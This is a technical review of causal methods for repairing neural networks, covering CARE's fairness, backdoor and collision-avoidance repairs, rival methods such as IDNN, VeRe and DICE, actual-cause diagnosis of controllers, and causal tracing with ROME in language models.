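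With α = 0.8, the search ended after 17 rounds, the last 10 of which had brought no improvement. The gap between men and women fell by 46%, from 0.0130 to 0.0070, or 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86, which means about 2 more wrong predictions per 100 people. The trade is worthwhile only if the engineer cares enough about meeting the limit, which Sun and colleagues call probably too strict for real use.

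### Results on nine networks

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three networks for each kind of fault. Besides the income classifier, the fairness tests used a network that assesses credit applicants (146 neurons) and one that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account (143 neurons). The backdoor tests used image classifiers, and the safety tests used three of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that takes five sensor readings and recommends one of five manoeuvres.

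| Network | Neurons | Fault | Fault before | Fault after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 139 | Gap by race | 4.31 points | 1.19 points | 88% | 85% |
| Income | 139 | Gap by age | 3.31 points | 2.30 points | 88% | 86% |
| Income | 139 | Gap by gender | 1.30 points | 0.70 points | 88% | 86% |
| Traffic signs | 107,595 | Backdoor | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% | Unchanged |
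| Handwritten digits | 31,610 | Backdoor | 98.7% | 0% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 67,226 | Backdoor | 99.8% | 0.07% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| ACAS Xu N2,9 | 305 | Property 8 | 100% | 0.65% | – | – |
| ACAS Xu N3,3 | 305 | Property 2 | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| ACAS Xu N1,9 | 305 | Property 7 | 100% | 0.14% | – | – |

These repairs took between three and nine minutes each on a dual-core computer with 8 GB of memory. In the credit network, CARE removed 99% of the gap by age but only 28% of the gap by gender, without losing accuracy in either case. In the bank network, it removed 95% of the gap by age, and accuracy fell by 1.25 points.

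Sun and colleagues conclude that CARE repaired every network. But they set a limit of 1 point, and two of the three repairs of the income classifier failed to meet it, leaving gaps of 1.19 points by race and 2.30 points by age. The algorithm as published would have reported that it could not repair the network. The listed accuracy loss for the race repair, 3.18 points, also exceeds the permitted 3, although rounding could explain that.

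The credit network was 100% accurate before repair. Since the dataset has only 1,000 records, this suggests that Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on records used to train the network. An unchanged score on such records is only weak evidence of how accurate the network is on new applicants.

For the backdoors, the attacker's trigger was a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image. Sun and colleagues assumed that the repairer did not know this, so they used an existing technique to reconstruct a trigger from the network, which did not look quite like the original. They used the reconstructed trigger both to guide the search and to measure success, on the same set of test images. The fall to almost 0% therefore shows that the reconstructed trigger no longer works. The original trigger could in principle still be partly effective, which testing with it would have revealed.

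The aircraft networks had a 100% violation rate before repair because Sun and colleagues deliberately collected, for each network, 10,000 inputs on which it violated the property. The rate therefore does not show how often the networks gave unsafe advice overall. After repair, 65 of these inputs still led to violations in N2,9, 14 in N1,9 and none in N3,3. Sun and colleagues also sampled 10,000 inputs that each original network had handled correctly and found no new violations after repair.

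This is good evidence that violations became rare, but it does not prove safety. Finding no violation among 10,000 random inputs shows with 95% confidence that the violation rate among such inputs is below 0.03%. Any remaining violations may all lie in one small region, and an aircraft entering it would repeatedly receive unsafe advice. A formal verifier can rule out violations in a region by checking every input in it. Sun and colleagues instead count a network as free of violations if the violation rate is below a chosen threshold, although they also write that safety-critical systems must satisfy their safety properties strictly.

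### Comparisons with other repair methods

Sun and colleagues compared CARE with one existing method for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Method | Fault removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | CARE | 61.9% | 1.7 points |
| Unfairness | Markov-chain method | 45.1% | 2.2 points |
| Backdoor | CARE | 99.9% | 1.5 points |
| Backdoor | NNRepair | 19.3% | 5.9 points |
| Safety violation | CARE | 99.7% | 0 |
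| Safety violation | PRDNN | 94.1% | 0.01 points |

The Markov-chain method, from the same research group, builds a simplified probabilistic model of the network to find the neurons to which fairness is most sensitive, then adjusts their weights with an optimizer. NNRepair uses activation patterns to look for suspicious neurons and computes new weights by solving a set of constraints, but it can change only one layer at a time. For the comparison with NNRepair, Sun and colleagues used two image classifiers from NNRepair's original evaluation. PRDNN changes the network's structure so that repair becomes a linear programming problem, which can be solved exactly and efficiently.

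Sun and colleagues posted the paper in April 2022 and a revised version in July. The revised version reports that the original safety comparison had errors in the sampling range for one aircraft network and in the modified code for PRDNN, and it gives corrected figures. Its text and table still disagree. The text puts CARE's lead at 2.2 points and its accuracy loss slightly above PRDNN's, while the table shows a lead of 5.6 points and a slightly smaller loss.

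Vares and Johnson observe that causal repair has no standard benchmarks, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. These rival methods also differ from CARE in how they choose neurons and how they compute new weights. CARE's lead over NNRepair could come entirely from the swarm search, for example. Testing whether the causal ranking helps requires changing only the ranking.

### Does the causal ranking help?

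Sun and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on all twelve repair tasks. They gave the same optimizer the same number of neurons, chosen by CARE, by gradient or at random. In a fourth version, the optimizer could change all the weights. Averaged over the tasks of each kind, the results were:

| Weights to change | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
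|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Gradient choice | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 64.0% |
| Random choice | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 36.5% |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 55.6% |

Across all twelve tasks, CARE removed an average of 80.8% of the fault, while choosing neurons at random removed 47.6%. This lead comes entirely from the backdoor and safety tasks.

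The backdoor results are the clearest evidence for the causal ranking. In the traffic-sign network, the optimizer removed the backdoor completely when it changed the neurons selected by CARE, but it removed only 1.7% of the attack's success with neurons selected by gradient and 0.5% with neurons selected at random. Accuracy differed little, so CARE did not remove the backdoor by damaging the network. In the safety tasks, gradient selection came close to CARE on two networks, removing 92.5% and 99.3% of violations, but removed almost none on the third.

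Random and gradient-based selection of neurons each removed more unfairness than CARE in four of the six fairness tasks. For the income classifier and age, random selection removed 99.9% of the unfairness and CARE only 30.5%, but random selection lowered accuracy by 10 points and CARE by 2.

A network can always be made fair by having it give everyone the same answer, but then it is useless. About three quarters of the people in the census data earn less than the threshold, so a network that always predicted a low income would be about 75% accurate. When the optimizer could change all the weights, it removed the gap by race and left the income classifier with an accuracy of 75%, so it may have found something close to this trivial solution.

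CARE avoided such losses, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to its focus on the neurons responsible for the fault. Another possible explanation is that CARE selected neurons with little influence on the output, so changing them could do little harm but also little good. The modest reductions for age and gender in the income classifier and for gender in the credit network fit this explanation. The large reductions for age in the credit and bank networks do not, because CARE removed at least 95% of those gaps with little or no loss of accuracy. Switching off the selected neurons and measuring the effect on accuracy would help decide between the two explanations.

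The choice of α also favoured CARE. Sun and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, chose one for each task after seeing the results of CARE's repairs, and then used the same values with the other ways of selecting neurons. In the bank network, CARE left a gap of 0.1 points at α = 0.1 and 3.68 points at α = 0.9. With a larger α, random selection might have lost less accuracy but removed less unfairness. A fairer comparison would vary α for every method and compare how much unfairness each removes at the same accuracy.

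Some of the accuracy losses are also hard to reconcile with the fitness formula. For gender in the income classifier, α was 0.8 and choosing neurons at random lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, which worsens the fitness by 0.8 × 0.112, or about 0.09. To make up for this, the share of unfair pairs would have had to fall by 45 percentage points. A network whose rates for men and women differed by only 1.3 points is unlikely to have had that many unfair pairs. A search that started from the original weights and kept the fittest network should therefore have kept the original. Perhaps the search did not start there, or it stopped at the first network that met the fairness limit. In either case, part of the accuracy loss came from the search and not from the choice of neurons.

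CARE ranked neurons by their effect on unfairness, whereas the gradient ranking it was compared with used the slope of the favourable label's score. A neuron that raises this score equally for men and women has a steep slope but adds nothing to the gap between them. A closer comparison would have used the gradient of the unfairness measure. In the fairness tasks, the experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of forcing large changes on a neuron from the benefit of measuring the right outcome.

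The version without localization, which searched over all the weights, never converged, but Sun and colleagues gave it only as much time as CARE's search over a tenth of the neurons. The result shows that localization helps when computing time is short, but leaves open whether a longer search would have found better repairs.

### What the score measures

Unlike Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Sun and colleagues do not subtract a baseline from the average. A neuron that has no influence on y therefore scores the normal average of y, and a neuron that causes the fault can score higher or lower than that.

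Suppose a network computes a favourable score of 0.3·h1 + 0.5·h2, where h1 is 1 for men and 0 for women and h2 depends only on education. Two people who differ only in gender receive scores that differ by 0.3. Fixing h1 at any value gives both people the same score, so y falls to 0, while fixing h2 leaves y at 0.3.

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| CARE's score, E[y given do(x = β)] | 0 | 0.3 |
| Change from the normal average of y | −0.3 | 0 |

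If "top 10%" means the highest scores, CARE would choose h2, the wrong neuron. Choosing the lowest scores would fix this example but could select the wrong neurons for backdoors, where a high score may mark a neuron that can produce the attacker's label. Subtracting the normal average and ranking neurons by the absolute difference would work in both cases. The paper does not discuss the direction of the ranking, and its code may handle this differently from the printed formula.

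In the safety tasks, CARE gives the highest scores to neurons that can push the network towards the desired advice. Changing these neurons may help repair the network even if they did not cause the violation. This could explain why CARE performed so well on the aircraft networks, but it would mean that the ranking identifies neurons that are useful to change more than neurons that caused the violation.

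The score also depends on β, but the paper does not give the value or values that Sun and colleagues used. The introduction to the published code (sunbingsmu, *care*) lists the script for each network but also gives no value for β. The best indication comes from a later paper with the same lead author, *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which describes CARE's score as an average over sampled values of β. If these values cover the neuron's range evenly, CARE's score is the quantity that Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract as their baseline.

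Such an average can still find the right neuron, but whether it does depends on the inputs. In the earlier small network, a trigger switches on both h1 and h2, and the fault measure is y = 2·h1. Averaged over values of β from 0 to 1, the score of h1 is 1 on any set of inputs. The score of h2 is the normal average of y, which is 0 on clean inputs and 2 on triggered ones. Ranking from high to low therefore puts h1 first on clean inputs and h2 first on triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues allow both kinds of input in their backdoor measure.

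The 2024 paper points out that an engineer who takes the range of β from sampled clean inputs may never see a neuron become active if only the trigger activates it. In the example, h1 is 0 on every clean input, so the only value to test is 0, and h1 and h2 both score 0. The later method therefore adds a constant to the neuron's normal activation, so that even an inactive neuron receives a nonzero value. It also measures the absolute difference from the normal average, which removes the ambiguity about the direction of the ranking.

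### Which neurons CARE considers

Sun and colleagues introduce CARE as a method for all layers, but in the backdoor tests they applied it only to the dense (fully connected) layers near the output, reasoning that convolutional layers tend to extract local features such as edges and textures. The trigger, a small white square, is itself a local feature, so the neurons that detect it may well be in the convolutional layers. The repairs still blocked the reconstructed trigger, probably because the dense layers can be changed so that they no longer respond to a signal that earlier layers pass on. The tests do not show where the backdoor arose or how CARE would perform on a convolutional layer.

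This restriction also reduced the computing time, because both the number of neurons to score and the computation needed for each run grow with the size of the network. CARE scored only the neurons in the dense layers, so the totals of up to 107,595 neurons in the image classifiers overstate the scale of the problem it solved. Vares and Johnson list the computation needed for the swarm search as a further limitation.

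The experiments also do not test the choice of a 10% cut-off. A fault that depends on three neurons does not need thirteen candidates, and each unnecessary one gives the optimizer another way to damage accuracy, while a fault spread over a third of the network may need more than thirteen. *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2024) raises the related objection that gradient-based and causal localization both depend heavily on rules of thumb for selecting layers or neurons and on the quality of the available examples of the fault.

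When ranking neurons, CARE fixes the value of one at a time, so it can miss two neurons when either alone is enough to produce the fault. The search changes all the candidates together and can therefore use combinations of them, but it cannot add a neuron that the ranking left out.

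## Other ways of choosing what to repair by intervention

CARE scores each neuron by averaging its effect over sampled inputs, then searches for a repair that minimizes a weighted sum of unwanted behaviour and lost accuracy. Other researchers have changed the search, calculated the score differently or dropped the search. For controllers, where the consequences of a mistake may appear only much later, some researchers intervene on decisions or whole layers instead of single neurons.

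### Keeping several repairs instead of one

In *Towards robust neural networks* (2024), Liu, Du and colleagues proposed a repair method based on counterfactual causality. According to Vares and Johnson, it models the network as a structural causal model, finds faulty neurons by counterfactual tracing and adjusts them with NSGA-III, a multi-objective search algorithm.

A counterfactual question is whether, in one particular run, the network would still have given its wrong output if a certain neuron had had a different value. Running the same input again with the neuron forced to that value gives the answer.

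CARE's score averages many such runs, so it can hide a neuron that matters in only a few of them. A record of each run would show which failures depend on that neuron.

CARE needs a value of α, the importance of accuracy, before the search begins, and Sun and colleagues tried several values for each task. A multi-objective search avoids this by treating the fault and the accuracy loss as separate quantities. It discards a repair only if another is at least as good in both respects and better in one. The remaining repairs form the Pareto front, and the engineer chooses among them afterwards. NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm, searches by repeatedly combining and randomly altering a population of candidate repairs. It also spreads the remaining repairs along the front so that they offer a range of compromises.

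Keeping the two quantities apart can also reveal repairs that no weighted sum would select. Suppose that three repairs are available:

| Repair | Fault remaining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 points |
| B | 3% | 3 points |
| C | 0% | 5 points |

The weighted sum is 5(1 − α) for A, 5α for C, and 3 for B whatever α is. The smaller of the sums for A and C is never more than 2.5, so a search like CARE's always ranks A or C above B. But only B satisfies an engineer who will accept at most 4% of the fault and a loss of at most 4 points.

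Vares and Johnson write that the method of Liu and colleagues takes a lot of computation, sometimes reduces accuracy and may not work on larger, real-world networks. Two members of the same group later kept the multi-objective search but replaced the counterfactual tracing. In *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead rank neurons by their Shapley values, which average a neuron's contribution over many combinations of other neurons. They tested this version on four repair tasks against seven specialized methods and concluded that it repairs a wide range of defects effectively.

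### Calculating bounds on an effect

CARE runs the network on a finite number of inputs and forced values, so it can miss an effect that appears only between or outside them. *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that calculates the effect symbolically. VeRe gives each neuron a "repair significance", an estimate of how much changing the neuron could help, and then optimizes the parameters of the neurons it identifies as problematic.

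The calculation uses linear relaxation, a technique from the formal verification of neural networks. Linear relaxation replaces each nonlinear function with two straight lines, one that is never above the function and one that is never below it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

Adding and scaling straight lines gives more straight lines, so a program can carry these bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the output, each a linear function of the neuron's activation. The bounds hold for every value in the chosen range, including untested ones.

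In the earlier backdoor example, the fault measure was y = max(0, h − 5), with h between 4 and 6. Here z = h − 5 lies between −1 and 1, so

0 ≤ y ≤ ½·(h − 4)

At h = 4 the upper limit is 0, so lowering h to 4 is certain to remove the fault. The slope of ½ also shows that h could matter over this range, whereas the gradient at h = 4 is 0 and gives no sign of this.

Such limits can be loose. At h = 5, for example, the true fault is 0, but the upper limit is 0.5. The gaps tend to grow from layer to layer and with the width of the range, so in a deep network the limits may be too loose to rank neurons well.

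In the backdoor tests, VeRe reduced the attack's average success rate from 98.47% to 0.38%, and the networks' performance fell by 0.9% on average. It also repaired the networks in all 36 safety tasks, with 99.87% generalization, meaning success on inputs beyond those that guided the repair. The remaining 0.13% matters in a safety task, and although VeRe uses verification techniques to choose neurons, it does not prove that the repaired network is safe. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by VeRe's first author, presents repairs that do come with a proof.

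### Making the intervention permanent

CARE and VeRe both choose neurons by the effect of intervening on them, then use an optimizer to make the repair. The optimizer may fail even when the neurons were well chosen. *Isolation-Based Debugging for Neural Networks* (Jialuo Chen et al., 2024) introduced IDNN, which avoids the optimization step. IDNN looks for the smallest set of neurons that removes the fault when frozen, meaning that each neuron gives the same output on every input, and then leaves them frozen.

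Freezing a neuron is a simple kind of weight change. The engineer sets all its incoming weights to 0 and adjusts its bias, the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, so that it always outputs the chosen value c. Each neuron in the next layer then receives a constant contribution from the frozen neuron. The engineer can add this contribution to the receiving neuron's bias and then remove the frozen neuron.

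The advantage is that the intervention is itself the repair. If freezing a set of neurons removes the fault on the test inputs, the repaired network will behave on those inputs exactly as it did in the test. IDNN also needs much less computation than retraining or a search over weights.

Freezing a neuron also removes its useful functions. Suppose a neuron's output is h = 3t + s, where t is 1 if the input contains a trigger and s is a feature that helps the network classify clean images. Freezing h removes both signals, whereas changing the weight of t from 3 to 0 would remove only the trigger signal. Freezing therefore suits faults in neurons that have little other use.

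Finding the smallest set is also hard. A layer of 100 neurons contains about 75 million sets of five, so a method has to use a ranking or rule of thumb to decide which sets to test.

Chen and colleagues tested IDNN on five datasets and three kinds of fault: backdoors, unfairness and weak classes (labels the network predicts unusually badly). They report that freezing a very small set of neurons was enough and that IDNN outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

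A later test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, was less favourable. *AtPatch* (2026) reports that IDNN failed to remove a backdoor from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In some configurations, the attack still had a high success rate after IDNN froze 80% of the neurons. According to the paper, the trigger's signal was spread over several attention maps, which control how much each part of the image influences the others. These maps could still pass the signal on after the neurons were frozen. IDNN and CARE also significantly reduced the network's accuracy.

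*AtPatch* presents a competing method that corrects the attention maps, so its choice of tests may favour that method. But it measured the attack on images not used in the debugging, which is a stricter test than the one Sun and colleagues used for CARE. The result also has a plausible explanation. The fault may travel through parts of the network that the method never considers, in which case even a perfect ranking of neurons would not find it.

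*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes DICE, an earlier method for unfair networks that also uses the intervention as the repair. DICE first finds the layer with the greatest influence on discrimination, then the most influential neurons in that layer. It forces a neuron on and measures how much discrimination changes. The repair keeps the neuron on if this makes the network fairer and switches it off if this makes the network less fair.

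The sign of the effect thus determines the repair, which avoids the ambiguity about high and low scores in CARE. The most helpful neurons changed discrimination by 4% to 55%, and the harmful ones by 0.6% to 18.3%. Some of these effects are so small that switching a single neuron would hardly improve the network.

### Faults that appear many steps later

A classifier treats each input separately, but a controller's output changes the system it controls, and the system's new state becomes the controller's next input. A bad decision may therefore cause a failure much later.

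The mountain car, a standard test problem, shows how this happens. A car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right before a deadline. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first back up the left hill to gain speed. A controller that immediately pushes the car to the right moves it towards the goal, and nothing looks wrong until the deadline passes about 100 steps later.

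Feedback also changes what an intervention measures. Forcing a neuron to a new value changes the controller's output, which changes the next input and every later activation. An engineer therefore can't average over a fixed set of inputs and has to rerun the whole simulation after each intervention. In the aircraft tests of CARE, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each piece of advice on its own.

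When a run fails, the engineer must also work out which of a hundred or more decisions were to blame. The average causal effect does not identify them, because it describes a tendency over many inputs. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causality for questions about a single event, such as why this car failed to reach the top.

### Actual causes and contingencies

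By the simplest test of causation, the "but-for" test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. If neurons h1 and h2 are both on and either can produce the fault alone, by this test neither caused it.

Halpern and Pearl solve this with contingencies. A contingency is a set of other variables that the engineer holds at chosen values while testing the suspect, even if those variables had different values in the real run. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, set out the definition as three conditions. The event X = x is an actual cause of a fault if:

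1. X = x and the fault both occurred in the real run.
2. Some contingency exists under which (a) changing X removes the fault, and (b) leaving X at x preserves the fault, even if the engineer also holds any of the remaining variables at their real values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The following table applies the second condition to h1, h2 and a third neuron k, which is on but does not affect the output.

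| Suspect | Contingency | Fault if the suspect is off | Fault if the suspect stays on | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | h2 off | No | Yes | Yes |
| h2 | h1 off | No | Yes | Yes |
| k | h1 and h2 off | No | No | No |

The last row shows why part (b) is necessary. Switching off h1 and h2 removes the fault whether k is on or off, so k passes part (a). It fails part (b) because the fault does not return when k stays on.

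An actual cause is not always a good target for a repair. In the example, h1 is an actual cause, but switching off h1 alone leaves the fault unchanged, so the engineer has to change both neurons. The definition serves to explain an event and assign responsibility for it. A contingency is a hypothetical situation that the real system may never be in, but a repair has to work in the real situation.

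Testing the definition can also take a lot of computation. Even 20 other neurons that are each on or off can be set in about a million ways. In general the problem is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour searched large collections of recorded runs for actual causes, to find a controller's earliest bad decision. They used 47 neural networks for the mountain car, more than 570 for a simulated lunar lander and a conventional autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter. For each failure, they looked for a successful run in which the controller had made a different decision in the same situation.

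They identified the first push to the right as the cause of one failed mountain car run. A run that began with a push to the left reached the goal. In the lunar example, two landers had drifted to the same point, 0.32 units to the left of the landing pad's centre. One fired its left engine and landed 0.02 units from the centre, while the other fired its main engine and landed 0.36 units away, outside the pad.

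To save time, their algorithm first looks for a possible cause in a small subset of the runs, then checks it on a simplified model that merges similar states. It processed 80,000 lander runs in under 250 seconds. Without this simplification, a general-purpose logic solver exceeded the 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs.

Comparing recorded runs cannot show how much of the final difference is due to one decision, because different controllers flew the two landers and may also have made different decisions afterwards. An intervention would better isolate the effect by changing only that decision in the failed run and letting the same controller continue. The method also only diagnoses the failure, so someone still has to change the controller.

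### Repairing a controller's behaviour

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do simulate such changes and use the result as a repair. They intervene on the output the controller gives for each input rather than on its neurons. They argue that a network's internal parameters are numerous and hard to analyse, that other learned controllers are structured quite differently, and that a manufacturer may keep the internals secret.

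Their method needs an exact simulator and a starting state from which the system fails. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs and outputs into small cells, and replace the controller with a table that lists one output cell for each input cell. Make the cells smaller until the table represents the controller closely enough to fail in the same way.
2. Fill in tables at random until one of them makes the simulated system succeed.
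3. Move the entries of the successful table back towards the original ones, a step at a time, and keep each step if the system still succeeds.
4. Report the original entries that still differ as the cause of the failure, and use the new table as the repair.

The steps in the third stage come from how Lu and colleagues build their causal model. Each variable is a yes-or-no statement of the form "for this input cell, the output is at level k or higher". A large change in the output alters more of these statements than a small one, so the method can select small changes over large ones.

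Lu and colleagues prove that if the method finds a cause, the repair works, because the method accepts a table only after the system has succeeded with it in simulation. The guarantee therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy and covers only the starting state that the engineer tested. They acknowledge that the repaired system may fail from other starting states.

If the random search finds no successful table, the method gives a statistical statement instead. The number of failed attempts it requires is

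N = (1/p − 1)·z²

where p is the largest share of successful tables that the engineer wants to rule out and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, N is 3,838. After that many failures in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all possible tables would succeed.

Lu and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the cause lies elsewhere, for example in the environment or in another component. This conclusion is much stronger than the statistics support. Their experiment has 252 input cells and 20 output cells, which gives 20²⁵², or about 10³²⁸, possible tables. Even 0.1% of them is about 10³²⁵, and Lu and colleagues themselves point out that a small share of a huge number can still be large.

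The random tables are also nothing like the original controller. Suppose an otherwise good controller has one wrong entry. A random table might correct that entry, but it would also scramble the other 251, and the system would probably fail for a new reason. The search could easily fail 3,838 times even though changing one entry would repair the controller. Testing small changes to the original table first would be a better way to find out whether the controller is at fault.

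#### The mountain-car experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that controlled the mountain car. Starting at rest in the valley, the car failed to reach its target within 110 steps. They divided position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, giving the 252 input cells. The random search found three successful tables, and all three still brought the car to its target after the third step of the method.

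The first repaired table differed from the original in 153 of the 252 cells, or 61%. Moving its entries back towards the original took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours on one processor core. A faster version, which uses binary search to choose the size of each step, took 880 simulations and 83 minutes.

Lu and colleagues describe the cause they find as minimal, but at least 43 of its 153 changes were unnecessary. A run of at most 110 steps passes through at most 110 cells, and the entries for cells that the car never enters do not affect the outcome. A likely reason for the extra changes is that the algorithm, as printed, goes through the entries only once. An entry may matter when the algorithm tests it but become irrelevant when later steps of the algorithm change the car's path. Repeating the process until no further entry can be restored would remove these extra changes.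 It could still miss cases in which the engineer can restore two entries together but neither alone.

The method also departs from the full definition of an actual cause, in a way that helps the repair. In their proof, Lu and colleagues leave the contingency empty, so they apply the but-for test to a whole set of entries. If they allowed contingencies, a single entry could count as a cause, with the other necessary changes as its contingency, but changing that entry alone would not bring the car to its target.

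#### What a table can and cannot repair

Intervening on behaviour works for any controller, including one whose internals the engineer cannot inspect. The result is also easy to read. For example, an entry might show that the car should push left instead of right at a certain position and speed, whereas a list of neurons and new weights gives no such explanation.

However, the table grows quickly with the number of inputs. The mountain car has only two inputs, but the collision-avoidance networks that Sun and colleagues repaired have five, and dividing each input into 16 intervals would produce more than a million cells.

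A table also does not generalize, because changing an entry affects only one cell. Changing a neuron's weights, by contrast, can correct the same mistake in many situations at once, including some that the engineer never tested, although it can also cause new mistakes there. Finally, because the repair is a table, the engineer has to either replace the network with it or train a network to imitate it.

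### Choosing which layer to adapt

Interventions can also be used to select a layer, rather than a single neuron or a whole behaviour. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, use them to decide which layer of a controller should keep learning while the system runs. The fault they want to correct is in the controlled system, not in the network. In their example, a spacecraft turns using four motor-driven reaction wheels, some of which lose part of their power. A conventional controller steers the healthy spacecraft, and a neural network trained on simulated failures adds corrections.

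A failure that differs from those in training may require new weights during the flight. Updating the whole network takes a lot of computation and can erase what it has learned, so several earlier methods update only the last layer. Taheri and colleagues instead choose the layer by experiment before the flight. They add small random offsets Δ to the weights of layer ℓ and simulate the spacecraft in a failure scenario that was not part of the training. They then measure the tracking error e, the difference between the spacecraft's actual and intended motion. The layer's score is

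ACE_ℓ = E[‖e‖ | do(W_ℓ + Δ)] − E[‖e‖ | W_ℓ]

where W_ℓ stands for the layer's weights and ‖e‖ for the size of the error. A negative score means that the offsets reduced the error on average. Taheri and colleagues select the layer with the lowest score, which is the one with the largest average reduction if any score is negative.

During the flight, only this layer's weights W change, at the rate

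dW/dt = Γ·δ·zᵀ − γ·W

Here z is the layer's input, δ is the tracking error carried back through the network to this layer, and Γ and γ are constants. The first term changes the weights to reduce the error, and the second keeps them from growing without limit.

Taheri and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is within a fixed bound. The proof assumes, among other things, that some constant set of weights for the selected layer would correct the failure almost completely. It applies to any layer that meets the assumptions, so the guarantee does not depend on the causal ranking. The ranking can only help to find a layer that makes the remaining error smaller.

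In their simulation, one wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness between 10 and 25 seconds into the flight, and another lost 75% between 20 and 50 seconds. The network had six layers, and the method selected the fourth. Updating this layer led to a smaller tracking error than updating the first layer, the fifth or none. The comparison does not include the second, third or last layer. Leaving out the last layer is the most serious gap because that is the layer usually updated, so the results cannot show that the causal choice is better than the usual one.

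The score may also miss a useful layer. The random offsets are as likely to be positive as negative, so their effects can cancel. Suppose w is one of the layer's weights and the error is 1 − w near w = 0. An offset of +0.1 reduces the error to 0.9, and an offset of −0.1 raises it to 1.1. The average is still 1, so the score is 0, even though increasing w would reduce the error.

For small offsets with standard deviation σ, the score is approximately

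ACE_ℓ ≈ ½ · σ² · (sum of the second derivatives of ‖e‖ with respect to the layer's weights)

The score thus measures the error's curvature, not its slope, but the updates during the flight depend on the slope. The score also grows with σ², and Taheri and colleagues allow a different σ for each layer, so the ranking can depend on this choice. Averaging the absolute change in the error would prevent the cancellation, but the score would still depend on σ.

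When every test requires a simulated flight, testing layers takes much less computation than testing neurons, because this network has 72 neurons but only six layers. Changing all the weights of a layer together can also reveal an effect that requires several of its neurons to change at once, which testing one neuron at a time would miss. However, testing a whole layer doesn't identify which of its neurons matter. The fourth layer has 225 weights, and the update rule can change all of them, including those that were already working well.

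## Interventions and edits in language models

Engineers who edit language models also have to choose a layer, because a single layer can contain tens of millions of weights. The fault is often a wrong or outdated fact, which the repair should replace without disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge. The best-known early method, from 2022, chose the layer by intervention. Later researchers tested this choice separately from the edit, so language models offer unusually direct evidence on whether the layer where interventions have the largest effect is also the best one to repair.

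### Causal tracing and ROME

A language model computes a list of activations, called a state, for each token at each layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this state. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains the layer's neurons, also adds to the state but processes each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that carry a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

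1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input representation of "Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the noise remains, but the experimenter resets one state to its clean value and lets the rest of the model compute as usual.

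Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that copies states from a clean run into a corrupted one. A state's indirect effect, or tracing effect, is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when the clean state is copied into the corrupted run. It measures whether restoring the state is enough to recover the fact, not whether the model needs that state.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that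 attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the sentence.

They then edited one of these blocks with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The activations k of the block's neurons act as a key that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is the information the model retrieves about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

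1. Find the key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neurons' activations over texts that place random openings before the name.
2. Search for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its completions of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace W with a matrix W′ that turns k* into v*:

W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes how the neurons' activations vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the edit hardly affects a subject whose key has little overlap with k* when weighted by C⁻¹.

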